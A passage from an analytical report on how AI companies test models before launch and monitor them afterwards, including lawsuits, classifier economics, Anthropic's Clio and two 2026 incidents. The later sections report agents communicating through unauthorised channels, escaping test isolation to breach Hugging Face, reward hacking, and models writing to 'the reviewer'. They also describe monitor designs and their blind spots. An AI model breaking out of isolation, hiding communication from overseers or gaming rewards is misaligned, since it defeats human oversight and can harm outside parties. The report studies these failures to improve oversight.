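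It is less clear whether OpenAI would now block a launch because of a model's behaviour. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, but it didn't give a minimum score for release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed a model called Astra in August 2026, during a run of security incidents, because hackers might misuse it. OpenAI's launch-blocking tests already covered misuse in 2025, so the delay doesn't show whether a problem with a model's personality could stop a release.

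OpenAI also kept the goal that had favoured HH. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue growth and safety together, but OpenAI's reviewers would again have to judge models that the company rated partly by how often people came back.

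### What the lawsuits allege

Families and state governments have since sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Their filings contain details about monitoring that the company hasn't published, but they present one side of each case and can't show how common such failures are.

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, so the trouble can't have started with the HH update. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems found 377 messages that met the company's definition of self-harm content. The *First Amended Complaint* in his parents' lawsuit alleges that those systems tracked his decline but never stopped it. If so, OpenAI had no adequate way of acting on what its systems measured.

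Another lawsuit concerns Alice Carrier, who died on 2 July 2025, about two months after the rollback. Her mother alleges that Carrier had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times since January 2024 and that OpenAI never alerted anyone, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Most of that period was before the April update, so the complaint is about how OpenAI monitored ChatGPT in general.

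In a third case, an alert did reach a person. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports a woman's claim that OpenAI flagged her former partner's account as a threat, but a member of its security team restored it the next day. The titles of his chats allegedly included "Violence list expansion". If this is true, better detection wouldn't have helped her, because the mistake came after OpenAI had flagged the account.

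Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI made GPT-4o available again. *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o*, by Harrison Dupré, describes a lawsuit that blames GPT-4o for the death of a Colorado man, Austin Gordon. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*. The company says it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support.

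Government investigators may obtain better evidence. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged, and asked about sycophancy (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. The records might show how the company weighed return rates against its testers' doubts. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed their own lawsuits, alleging that OpenAI had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The allegations remain unproven (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). OpenAI responded by pointing to its age-specific protections (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

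PPC Land reports that Florida, which had sued in June, quoted OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Other companies may conclude that a frank explanation of a failed launch would help the other side in a lawsuit.

### Reports of shortened testing

Several of the lawsuits also claim that OpenAI rushed the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The claim goes back to a July 2024 Washington Post report, in which three people said safety staff had felt pressure to hurry through tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers compressed the work into one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

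OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the testing team said that one week had been enough but conceded that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests and agreed with executives that, if the results were alarming, the company would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. This precaution was sensible, but it depended on someone having time to recognise an alarming result. The team had warned the internal Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the findings.

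OpenAI said in 2024 that it would allow more time for testing. In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The newspaper had spoken to eight people (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The model being tested was o3, and people involved described less thorough tests and insufficient resources (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). Three weeks later, in its account of the sycophancy failure, OpenAI said it had "extensive evaluation and testing in place" for the severe risks it knew about.

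The number of days spent on testing is only a rough measure of care, because automated tests run faster than human ones and a team that has already tested a nearly finished model may need little time for the final version. A cut in testing resources is harder to justify, but the claim that one occurred comes from anonymous testers.

The lawsuits add little independent evidence because they repeat remarks from the 2024 newspaper report. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. Florida's complaint makes a similar claim, as quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The allegation about Altman goes further than the newspaper report and would need its own evidence.

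Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries blame the April 2025 failure on a lack of time. The update would probably have passed a longer review with the same tests, because none of those tests measured sycophancy. An extra week would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out why its testers thought the model was off.

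## How monitoring works after release, and what it costs

ChatGPT's flattery was so obvious that users complained almost immediately. Most faults are harder to spot, and a company has to find them among millions of ordinary conversations. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that it is safe to combine two medicines that are dangerous together. The company will fix the fault and test for it next time only if the conversation gets through every step in the table.

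| Step | What happens to the conversation | How it can get lost | Who must attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The company stores it, with the version of the model that answered | The company keeps no record, or deletes it for privacy | Engineers |
| Sampling or classification | Software picks it out of the day's traffic | The classifier doesn't recognise the advice as dangerous | The classifier's maintainers |
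| Triage | Software or staff rank it by urgency and decide whether a person should examine it | It looks less urgent than an apparent threat of violence | The monitoring team |
| Human review | Someone reads it and judges the advice | The reviewer is no pharmacist and finds the answer convincing | Reviewers and specialists |
| Escalation | The reviewer takes it to people who can change the product | They treat it as a one-off | Managers and engineers on call |
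| Correction | Engineers retrain the model or restrict the topic | The repair covers these two medicines but no others | Engineers and whoever approves the change |
| New test | Staff add drug combinations to the next launch review | Nobody tells the launch team | Both teams |

Losses at these steps compound. If each of the seven steps passes on 90% of the real faults that reach it, only 48% of all real faults (0.9^7) lead to a new test. So a company with an excellent classifier may still learn little from how people use its system.

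Rao and colleagues, who drew up NIST's six categories of monitoring, list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges. If a chatbot runs on one firm's servers and looks up medicines in another firm's database, neither firm has a full record of a wrong answer. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) propose that developers of health care AI would track drift and stability, while the organisations that adopt a product would check whether people use it safely. The team, most of whom work for Google, warn that each side may be unable to see the other's data.

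A random sample of traffic gives an unbiased estimate of how common a fault is, including faults that nobody expected, but it usually misses rare ones. An automated classifier can search all the traffic for rare faults, though it mostly finds the kinds its makers anticipated.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it produces 950 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so under 1% of its flags are correct.

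In general, let *p* be the share of conversations that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Then

share of flags that are real = *s*·*p* / [*s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is a hundred times smaller than *f*, so false flags outnumber real ones by about a hundred to one. Catching every harmful conversation would add only 50 real flags and leave the share of flags that are real below 1%. Halving *f* would nearly double that share and halve the reviewers' work.

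At five minutes a flag, the company would need about 1,050 people reading for eight hours every day. It can cut that number by adding a second automated stage that checks each flag more closely. Suppose this stage sends reviewers 95% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | Real flags | False flags | Share that are real | Harmful conversations missed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
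| Classifier alone | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% | 50 | about 1,050 |
| With a second stage | about 900 | about 1,000 | 47% | about 98 | about 20 |

With the second stage, the company needs 28 reviewers working a five-day week instead of about 1,470, but it misses almost twice as many harmful conversations. The saving also depends on the second stage having information or skill that the first lacks. If both stages misclassify crime fiction as real threats, the second will pass most of those false flags on to the reviewers.

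Human review costs far more than the first round of screening. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of two-stage checking of web traffic, puts the cost of screening ten million short requests a day at about $93,000 a year with one model and $614,000 with another. If the cheaper model sends 0.1% of harmless traffic to the second stage, that stage becomes the larger expense once each examination costs more than about three cents. Five minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour costs $2.50, so reviewing all 101,000 daily flags would cost about $92 million a year, compared with about $1.7 million for the 1,900 that remain after the second stage.

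A small review team is also easy to overload. Twenty people can read 1,920 flags a day, barely more than the 1,900 or so that arrive. If five of them spend four weeks on a launch, the team falls behind by about 13,000 flags. Once they return, the full team can clear fewer than 20 old flags a day, so the backlog will last about two years unless the company brings in help. Closing the old flags unread would clear the backlog, but about 6,000 of them would be real.

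A launch can increase the number of flags while also taking away the people who review them. For example, a new feature for nurses would bring in many harmless questions about overdoses. If these raised *f* from 0.1% to 0.2%, false flags would double within days.

The company can't count its misses directly. With about 98 harmful conversations hidden among almost 100 million, a team that read 10,000 unflagged conversations a day would find one about every hundred days. OpenAI partly addresses this problem in its internal monitoring. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, it sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity that the first stage doesn't flag. In a public chatbot with 100 million daily conversations, 5% would mean another five million examinations a day, so a smaller sample would be more realistic.

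### What reviewers can't see or judge

Privacy rules limit which conversations staff may read. At Anthropic, only a small number of authorised staff may read conversations flagged for breaking the company's rules, according to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the company's analysis tool. Anthropic has agreed to retain no data from some business customers, and it excludes them from the analysis. Tamkin and colleagues add that reading distressing conversations all day can harm reviewers.

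Even after reading the whole conversation, a reviewer may not know whether an answer was harmful. If the user asked about two medicines, she can consult a pharmacist, but the company will probably never learn whether the user took them. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe the speed of human review as a bottleneck. They recommend using AI graders for most answers and having experts check that the graders' judgements match their own.

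Classifiers also need a steady supply of human judgements, or labels, to stay accurate as traffic changes. In the experiments of *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), each successful repair of a drifting safety classifier took 600 or 900 labels, which is 50 or 75 hours of work at five minutes a label. In two of the five test runs, the last change in traffic raised no alarm, so there was no audit and nobody collected labels. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 streams of traffic without drift. A manager short of reviewers will be tempted to make such an alarm less sensitive, which would save labels but let more drift go unnoticed.

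### Escalation and correction

A confirmed fault has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts in its internal monitoring. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

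Maintaining that speed takes a lot of staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes just over four people working 40-hour weeks. Doing this for three teams would take about 13. A company needs fewer people if staff can sleep until an alert wakes them, but anyone woken will be less able to help with a launch the next morning.

When an AI system gives wrong medical advice, the problem is rarely urgent enough to wake anyone, so engineers have to fit it in with their other work during office hours. They must reproduce the fault, choose a repair and check that it doesn't make other answers worse. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues consider it crucial to use the findings in the requirements, training and evaluation of the next version. The launch team may not welcome this, because the next version could fail any test that is added.

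### Harms that no single conversation shows

Some harms don't show up in a single message, or even a single conversation. A person may come to depend on a chatbot over six months without ever saying anything a classifier would flag.

Rereading long conversations helps with harms that build up within them, but it is expensive. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets out how the cost of an AI monitor depends on how much text it reads and writes, how often it checks and how many judgements it averages. In simplified form,

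cost = (price of reading × text read) + (price of writing × text written × number of judgements)

In a conversation of 50 equally long messages, a monitor that checks each message once reads 50 messages. One that rereads the whole conversation after each new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275, about 25 times as much. A monitor that reads the conversation only once, at the end, also reads 50, but any harm may already be done by then. The prices of reading and writing also vary roughly tenfold between large and small models.

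Aggregate analysis looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's Clio first has a model summarise each conversation, for instance by describing the task the user wanted done. It then groups similar summaries, gives each group a title and description, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore. When Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, analysing 100 million a day would cost about $18 million a year, though a company could learn most of the common patterns from a sample.

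Anthropic used Clio to identify a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to generate search-engine keywords. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across conversations showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

Anthropic has also used Clio to watch for unexpected problems after launches. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and then ran Clio on a large sample of the conversations in which Claude did so. Its safety staff used the results to adjust their safeguards and act against accounts. The launch therefore led to more monitoring of the new feature, though older features may have received less attention in the meantime.

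The tool can also check other parts of the monitoring process. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was and compared its ratings with those of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The two broadly agreed when averaged over groups of conversations (a correlation of 0.71). But the classifiers wrongly flagged people seeking advice on their CVs and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal problems that both the model and the classifiers miss.

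For general research, Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves private details out of each conversation's summary, and the tool discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. The model also leaves private details out of the group descriptions, and a final check removes any that remain. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the results. *CLIOPATRA: Extracting Private Information from LLM Insights*, a paper from March 2026, challenges this kind of protection. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Removing a spam network would be hard without this access, but the published privacy results don't cover everything these staff can see.

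Clio works poorly for rare events, since a single case of extreme misuse doesn't form a group. It also can't show what people do after a conversation ends. To learn whether a chatbot is slowly making people lonelier, a company needs to survey the same people over time, as OpenAI and MIT did. Such a study is slow and has to recruit willing participants.

### The cost in computing power

In an August 2026 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing being monitored, meaning the computing a model uses to produce its output. OpenAI notes that the proportion varies substantially between kinds of work.

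The estimate covers monitoring of OpenAI's internal research. In August, the company required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model could use tools. After finding on 7 August that a newer model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, it also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. A spokesperson said that the cost reflected internal research and that customers wouldn't pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. Monitoring would add 2% to the company's inference costs if that share were 10%, and 10% if it were half.

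An AI agent may work for hours and leave a long record of reasoning and tool use, which takes more checking than a short chat about medicines. The 20% figure therefore can't be used as the overhead of monitoring a public chatbot.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, estimates that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost. The researchers instead trained activation probes, small classifiers that examine the numbers a model computes internally. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. Combining a probe with a language model that examined only the uncertain cases gave better results than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The tests covered only requests related to cyberattacks, and they examined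 users' input but not the model's answers.

OpenAI's system also begins with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the agent's reasoning and tool use. An AI investigator then examines anything suspicious and can run code to check the evidence. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI skips the probes for its frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, and sends both straight to the reviewing model. That may be one reason OpenAI's overhead is so much higher than that of Google DeepMind's combination.

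Computing for monitoring is a recurring cost that grows with the amount of work being monitored. A company short of processors before a launch could free some immediately by checking less often, but any resulting harm would appear later.

### Three bugs that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In August and September 2025, Claude gave some users worse answers than usual, and Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the software and servers that run Claude. A launch review of the models themselves would not have found these bugs.

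| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | Software began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers |
| Early August | Users began to report worse answers |
| 25–26 August | Anthropic introduced two more bugs, one of which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers |
| Late August | The reports became frequent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation |
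| 29 August | A routine change in how servers share traffic sent many more requests to the wrong place |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, the first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2–12 September | Engineers corrected the routing and withdrew the changes behind the other two bugs |

About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

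A rough calculation suggests why tests could miss the first bug. Suppose Anthropic had tested Sonnet 4 on 1,000 questions, of which it normally answers 90% correctly, and the bug spoiled half of the correct answers it affected. If the bug affected 0.8% of requests, the score would fall by less than 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of such a score is about one point, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from chance. If the bug affected 16% of requests, the score would fall by about seven points, which would be hard to miss, but only if the test questions ran on the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic also explains that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which made the damage harder to measure.

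The users' reports were also confusing. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, which meant many customers noticed nothing wrong. Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August but didn't immediately connect them with the routine traffic change it had made that day. Its privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis, because engineers couldn't freely examine problem conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

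The third bug shows how a fix can expose another problem. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect answers.

Anthropic took about a month from the start of the misrouting to correct it, whereas OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's flattering update in four days. This is probably mainly because the update changed every conversation, while the misrouting at first affected fewer than one request in 100. The misrouted requests went to servers Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, handling much longer inputs, so preparations for a launch damaged a product people were already using. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it had moved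 staff from monitoring to the new feature.

Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also promised tools for investigating user feedback without compromising users' privacy.

### What companies publish about monitoring

Such detailed accounts are unusual, and Anthropic wrote that it doesn't normally share this much about its infrastructure. It does keep a public log of service incidents. In the entry for the quality problem, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that it knew the causes and had fixes in place. The log gives outsiders dates, but an incident appears there only after the company has recognised it.

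Anthropic also publishes what it learns from aggregate analysis. The tool it uses, announced in Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according to an update on the announcement page. In a pilot project that year, three outside research groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude. They saw only aggregate data, which protects users but prevents the researchers from checking the summaries against the original conversations.

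In October, OpenAI followed its August post with a longer description, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which covers the layers of the monitoring system, what the monitors have found in internal traffic, and safeguards for outside use of Astra. By then the company was monitoring all reinforcement learning, evaluations and tool use by models at least as capable as Astra, and all internal Codex traffic, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. An adjusted version of the system also covered some public use of its models. OpenAI replayed the records of a July break-in by its agents and found that the new system would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached the target. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of this test has been published.

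Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this monitoring. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations that study AI systems, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Testing only the classifiers would cover just the early steps of monitoring. To find out whether a launch slows the later steps, the assessors would also need to see how many alerts staff close without reading and how many confirmed faults lead to a new test.

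## Missed warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described warnings that their staff had overlooked or dismissed earlier in the year. In both cases, models reached outside systems without authorisation. The models were being tested, either inside the company or with an outside partner, so the cases apply to released systems only by analogy.

Alerts about a test go through much the same steps as alerts about a public chatbot. But a test has no customers to complain when something goes wrong, and a company can stop the test without taking a product away from millions of people.

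### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In July, during tests of hacking ability, agents running mainly on one of these models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a 16-entry timeline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds a June alert that OpenAI mentioned in its technical report but left out of that timeline.

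| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same channel | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–8 July | Heavy activity by the agents put a shared internal service out of action | The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
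| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests and connected the agents to the break-in |

The alert on 27 June is the most revealing of these warnings because detection worked and the responders found the right cause, but they misjudged how serious it was. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

The July outage gave OpenAI another chance, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the unauthorised channel or understand what the agents' messages meant. They treated the outage as a security fault in one service and repaired it. The repair also happened to wipe the agents' messages, but it did not fix the underlying cause, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again.

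Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The people who asked apparently didn't know that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, although one of the company's teams had first seen the agents breaking the rules about seven weeks earlier.

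OpenAI accepted slightly more blame in its blog post than in the technical report published the same day. In the report, as quoted by Axios, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response"; in the blog post, it wrote that those signals "should have".

### Watching the riskiest work

OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on the hacking tests. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI said monitoring had been "especially focused on" internal deployments of its most advanced models and on major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The company did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

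A company with limited staff and computing power has to rank its risks. OpenAI ranked its risks as it did because these models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The hacking tests were supposed to run without internet access, which may have made them look safer, but they were safer only while the isolation held.

A company that monitors only the work it ranks as risky gets little evidence about whether the ranking is right. It would get more by also checking a small random sample of the work it considers safe. OpenAI's newer system does something similar by sampling activity that its first stage hasn't flagged.

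OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have given early warning of the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because investigators had used what they learned from the incident to make their monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour. Staff had also received one alert, on 27 June, and let the evaluation continue, so another alert would have helped only if they had responded differently. A newer OpenAI rule on pausing activity is meant to ensure that they would.

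OpenAI's investigation found some warning signs that did not appear in any single alert. Unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The investigation also found that the hacking test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever answered correctly. These made up 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages during the break-in. Agents that couldn't solve a task honestly rarely gave up, and some took increasingly risky steps instead.

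### Anthropic's two safety drives

Anthropic spent part of spring 2026 checking its own training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, for faults. A faulty environment may be impossible to solve honestly, or may allow reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted. By that spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults appeared faster than staff could fix them.

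In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use and required each repaired one to pass a new review before returning to training.

A freeze gives reviewers time to catch up, but it doesn't keep the backlog from growing again. If software flags ten environments a week and reviewers can deal with eight, 52 are waiting after 26 weeks. Freezing new work for four weeks lets the reviewers clear 32, but the backlog then grows by two a week as before, unless the company makes fewer faulty environments or reviews them faster. Anthropic tried to do both by setting a common specification for environments and rebuilding its review process.

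In some cases, reviewers also dismissed valid flags as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also wants to make its flags more precise, which suggests that many were false. A reviewer who has seen many false flags and has a growing queue will be tempted to dismiss the next one quickly.

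Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments it knew were faulty to find out what such faults can do. In simulations, the model was willing to take harmful actions to complete its task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment can't show how much harm the dismissed flags caused, because the model trained on a concentrated set of faulty environments. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect quality control contributed to the incidents it found later.

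The other drive was a company-wide effort to strengthen security, which Anthropic's security team began in early April. It took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* presents the reassignment as current in August, but Anthropic dates it to the spring, before it knew of the incidents.

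New features gave way to safety work here, which is the opposite of crowding out. Yet Anthropic admits that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run with third parties. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally only had software review a sample of the records afterwards.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in hacking tests built by an outside partner. It had found them through a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident, rather than through routine monitoring. In a September assessment, Anthropic said this first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed some relevant ones. Staff found these in August while gathering material for the research organisation METR, and among them was a fourth incident, from January.

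Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for Claude to examine, and the search found no other case as serious. The company finished within weeks of finding the fourth incident, so a shortage of computing power probably doesn't explain why the January incident went unnoticed for seven months, and it is more likely that nobody had thought to look.

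### How a safety goal can narrow attention

Exit criteria protect safety work by keeping people on it until they finish, but they may also make this kind of gap more likely. A team that must complete a list before returning to its own projects has little reason to ask what the list leaves out. Anthropic's engineers may have behaved like the students who proofread less thoroughly when they had a specific goal.

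The criteria aren't public, so this is only a plausible explanation. A simpler one is that the drive covered Anthropic's own systems, while the incidents happened in a partner's environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. A looser instruction to "improve security" might also have missed the partner's tests.

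The case shows that moving many people to safety work isn't enough to cover every risk. A few people without a list might have found the problem sooner if their job had been to look for whatever the 150 engineers had been told to ignore or had never heard of. The radiology research similarly suggested adding a reviewer with a different goal.

Speed also affected how Anthropic interpreted the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims, and that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited its first analysis. Early publication is useful to outsiders, but here it made the first public explanation too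 mild.

### How harmless warnings become normal

People may also see a warning, understand it, and stop worrying because nothing bad follows. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Her book is the best-known account of what this report calls organisational drift.

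The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals to contain hot gas. After several flights, engineers found that gas had damaged the seals, which the design did not allow for. Each time, they studied the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and came to accept that amount of damage. The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against flying in unusually cold weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice. A seal failed, and the seven people aboard died.

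Vaughan argued that NASA managers mostly followed the safety rules, but years of safe returns had changed what everyone regarded as a normal risk. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. She thought schedule pressure mattered too, mainly because it had become part of how people at NASA thought about their work. If she is right, a rule against ignoring warnings will do little good in a company whose staff no longer recognize them as warnings.

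The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a risk of up to about one in eight per flight.

A near miss, in which a safeguard fails but luck prevents harm, should often make people more worried. Suppose a company tests agents in an isolated system, and

weekly risk of harm = chance of a breakout × chance that a breakout does harm

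An AI company's engineers might at first put the weekly chance of a breakout at 1 in 1,000 and the chance that a breakout does harm at 1 in 10, so the weekly risk of harm is 1 in 10,000. Then agents break out and do no harm. The engineers might reasonably halve their estimate of how often breakouts do harm, to 1 in 20. But they have also learned that the isolation is much weaker than they thought. If they now put the weekly chance of a breakout at 1 in 10, the weekly risk of harm is 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher. If they considered only the lack of harm, they would wrongly lower their estimate of the risk.

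Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found experimental evidence of this mistake in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, including students and NASA staff, read about a manager in charge of launching an unmanned spacecraft who skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and a review by colleagues because he was short of time. In one version the mission succeeded without trouble, in another the flaw caused trouble but luck saved the mission, and in a third the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the failure, although he had made the same decisions each time.

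In another of their experiments, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might damage it. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to people treating a near miss as a disaster avoided, when they could equally treat it as one that almost happened.

These participants were judging short written scenarios with nothing at stake, whereas an engineer on call knows the system and may have good reason to think an alert is harmless. People also don't always dismiss near misses. In an August post about its own security, METR (2026) described two incidents in which outsiders stole a key to use public AI models at its expense and probed its systems without getting any sensitive data. It treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

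Anthropic also acted early on a small warning sign in February. While training its Mythos Preview model, staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. They suspected reward hacking, discarded three days of training and changed the environments. Discarding three days of work was probably an easier decision than stopping a run after months would have been.

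Vaughan's account fits the OpenAI case only loosely. At NASA, largely the same engineers saw similar damage over several years and gradually accepted more of it. At OpenAI, fewer than six weeks passed between the late May observation and the outage, and different people apparently handled the signs. The on-call staff in June may have thought the behaviour normal, but no published evidence shows that they did. Anthropic's reviewers are a closer match, since they judged many flags of the same kind. Anthropic could test whether they had become more tolerant by asking new reviewers to re-examine dismissed flags from each month and checking whether the share of wrong dismissals had risen.

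### Hindsight, ownership and novelty

Hindsight makes missed warnings look worse than they were. The alert on 27 June stands out now that we know about the break-in, but the people on call saw it among other alerts. How badly they erred depends partly on how often similar alerts turned out to be false alarms, and the same is true of the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

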